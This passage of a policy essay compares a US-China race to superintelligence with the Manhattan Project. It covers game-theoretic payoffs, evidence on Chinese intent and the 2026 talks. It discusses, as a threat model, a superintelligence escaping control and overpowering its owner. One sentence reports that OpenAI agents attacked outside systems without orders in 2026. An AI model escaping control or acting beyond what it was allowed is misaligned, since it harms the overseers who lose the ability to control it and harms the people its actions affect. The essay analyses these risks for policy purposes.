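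Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget and came amid deep cuts to research grants. By July 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported a figure of $5 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost at least six times as much, and its share of national output was more than 35 times as large.

The work is also spread across 297 projects in the first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) reports that the aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. With this breadth and timescale, the mission is a research programme rather than a sprint. The order shows that race language helps win support for AI spending, but the government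 has not yet done what Aschenbrenner and the commission proposed.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing defeats itself. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Then they work out what would follow from an American sprint:

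1. China would see a threat to its survival, because the United States could soon disable its nuclear deterrent. It would have a reason to sabotage or bomb the data centres before the project finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited.
2. The United States could escape this danger if China did not understand what was coming, but then China would not be racing either. Secrecy would also help, but the data centres are probably too large to hide. China might hold back if it expected to win, but in that case the race would be close and the United States might lose.
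3. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest.
4. If the Americans did keep control, the people running the system would have more power than elections and courts could check.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", another name for Jervis's stag hunt, in which each would race only because it expected the other to.

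Whether that is true depends on how dangerous winning would be. In this example, with invented numbers, a country values its own safe victory at 20, its rival's safe victory at −60, a disaster at −100 and both countries holding back at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the low-danger case, the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do. In the high-danger case, those chances are 30 and 40 per cent.

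| What the countries do | Value if danger is low | Value if danger is high |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country races | 8 | −16 |
| Both race | −36 | −52 |
| Only the rival races | −64 | −72 |

When the danger is low, the country does best by racing while its rival holds back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma and neither can trust the other's promises. When the danger is high, the country does best if both hold back. But in both cases it should race if it is sure that the rival is racing. Letting the rival win would be better only if a second racer made disaster far more likely, here by raising the chance from 30 to more than 65 per cent. People who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether to race if they have different beliefs about China.

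### The triple risk

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a nuclear power is unlikely to attack another over research that looks harmless. But nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because China claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

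On loss of control, they build on *Against racing to AGI* (2025), in which two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued that racing leaves less time for safety research and takes people and money away from it. The two also argued that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks, and that a lead gained by racing might not last, because spies could steal the technology.

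Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead over China to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government with losses it could bear. It also assumes that the US government would want to use the lead for safety, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

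The events of 1945 support this last doubt, because Groves refused to wait for settled weather before the test in New Mexico even though no rival was close to building a bomb.

### How supporters of racing can reply

Supporters of racing can point to the critics' own doubts about war, because the first step in Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if China is unlikely to bomb American data centres. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Such protection would give China less reason to attack, but it would also give the United States less reason to race, since coming second would no longer be fatal.

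Katzke and Futerman's reply on verification is better. Mutual restraint works only if each country can check on the other, and they think this is possible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. In 2026 that seems doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and can use the same computers to serve customers and to train the next model. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that wanted to compare their progress, could not agree on how to measure it, and rival governments would find it harder.

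Supporters can also argue that if China were racing and the United States held back, the mistake might be permanent. Ord defends the decision to race Germany in the same way. But the Manhattan Project mainly cost money, whereas an AI sprint might itself cause a catastrophe, so a small chance that China is racing is not enough to justify a sprint.

A national project might make development safer by ending the race among American companies. In the 2013 racing model, the highest safety level that a leader can choose is its lead divided by its enmity towards the follower. Suppose that the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of the next one and its enmity is 0.25, which gives a safety level of 0.4. If all the American companies merge and China is 0.3 behind, the merged project can choose full safety at the same enmity. But its leaders would probably mind a Chinese victory much more than an American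 competitor's. If their enmity is 0.75, the safety level is still 0.4, so the merger has not made development safer.

High enmity is a realistic worry. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Rendall and colleagues, who quote this warning, compare the officials' attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Compton's remark about accepting Nazi slavery expressed the opposite view.

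Even people who want a national project find it hard to design. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and researchers at leading AI companies, warns that setting up and securing such a project "wouldn't be easy". If China could steal the results, the project would speed up AI development in both countries without lengthening the American lead.

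### Is China trying to win?

Evidence that China is close behind shows that it is able to compete, not that it is trying to win.

| Date | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | A government plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Ambition in AI generally |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner rates the best Chinese language models level with those of second-tier American companies | Able, but some way behind |
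| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that its goal is AGI | One company is trying |
| August 2025 | The "AI Plus" policy promotes the use of AI throughout the economy | The government wants wide adoption |
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu, the head of the technology company Alibaba, names superintelligence as the ultimate goal | A large company is trying |
| November 2026 | Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead | Close behind |

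China's computing capacity is harder to judge. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's best AI chip gave a third to a half as much performance for the money as Nvidia's. He did not think this would stop China. By his figures, making the chips accounts for at most about 12 per cent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the cost of making them would add no more than about 24 per cent to the total. He also noted that in the previous decade China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the total US capacity. He could not say how many chips China would be able to make.

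Chip supply seems to have remained a problem. Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek was short of advanced chips, not money. AI chips and export controls were still among the main disputes when Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 19 November 2026, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China would probably care less about American export rules if it could make enough good chips itself.

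Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They also see less secrecy, and looser controls on technology, than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have released many of their best models for public download, which a government seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to allow.

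The American government has not always acted as if it were in a decisive race either. Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration had already allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

There is evidence on the other side. The statements by Liang and Wu came from Chinese executives, not American lobbyists. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests they saw these people's knowledge as a national asset. Public policy documents are also weak evidence about secret plans, just as the German physics journals were. Better evidence would be something hard to hide, such as the government taking over most of the country's AI chips or its best researchers ceasing to publish.

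Chinese companies are therefore real rivals of American ones, but there is little sign that the Chinese state is sprinting toward superintelligence. Belfield's warning about illusory races applies only in part. Unlike Germany in 1942, China is already close behind, so it could start a sprint quickly if its leaders decided to.

The Soviet Union may be the better comparison, because it began its crash program only after the American one had succeeded. Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could similarly provoke China into a race it has not yet joined.

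### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to begin talks on AI. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and the two countries would also open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

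CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could cause confusion, since an agreement on "super intelligence" might now cover anything from an ordinary chatbot to a system that no one can control.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and remained far apart on AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,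 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

The incident channel is probably the most useful result. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in 2026, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not intended an attack. But the two governments have announced no limits on what either may build and no way for one to inspect the other. The talks have therefore not yet resolved the trust dilemma, because neither government has given the other a reason to trust it.

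Xi's call for cooperation is also only weak evidence that China is not racing, because the country that is behind gains more from a slowdown. The leading country proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946 but rejected it in 2026.

### Differences that add to race pressure

Around 2019, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina noted that no AI project came close to the cost of the bomb, and that nobody feared AI as the physicists had feared Hitler. Both differences have since shrunk. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 alone raised about twice what the bomb had cost, allowing for inflation, and Aschenbrenner writes about China with an alarm similar to Szilard's about Hitler.

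Martin and Halina also argued that money could buy a bomb because physicists already understood fission, whereas nobody understood intelligence. Since then, developers have made AI much more capable by using more data and computing power, without fully understanding how it works. A sprint is therefore more likely to succeed than it seemed in 2019, but its developers may not be able to predict what their system will do.

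One government ran the Manhattan Project, and Groves could order a laboratory to stop competing. AI companies have separate owners, and by Amodei's estimates the leading American ones are closer to one another than to any in China. Much of the pressure to race would therefore remain even if China stopped competing.

The rivals are also real, and anyone can test a competitor's new model on the day it goes on sale. A company is therefore less likely to repeat Compton's mistake of 1942, although it still can't see the models that others keep for internal use. Better information would have calmed the Allies, but an AI company that studies its competitors will usually find that they are close behind. A successful product can also make competitors rush to respond, as ChatGPT did with Google.

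An AI race has no agreed finishing line. Everyone at the New Mexico test knew that the bomb had worked, but Martin and Halina point out that researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. There may never be a day when the winner can relax and the others have a reason to stop. However, a company that comes second can still sell its product, so finishing first matters less to anyone who doesn't expect a decisive advantage.

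### Differences that reduce it

The United States and China are at peace, so nobody can argue, as Groves did, that more soldiers die with each day of delay. Amodei and Bostrom make a similar argument about the sick, but no enemy is killing them, and their survival depends on more than how soon AI arrives. In peacetime, governments can also negotiate, employees can resign in public and newspapers can report on the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 even though strong rivals were close behind, whereas Los Alamos sped up in 1945 when it had no strong rival close behind it.

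A superintelligence that escaped control could also harm everyone, including the country that built it, so winning the race would be no protection. This danger is more like the one Teller raised, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, than like the danger of a German bomb, which an American one might have deterred.

This difference reduces race pressure only for people who take the danger seriously and think their rival does too. Someone who expects a careless rival to build superintelligence anyway may decide to build it first, hoping to do so more safely. Anthropic makes a similar argument for staying at the frontier.

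However, rivals share an interest in preventing an AI from escaping human control, and they could act on it without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose that countries share methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no state would benefit if a rival lost control of its system.
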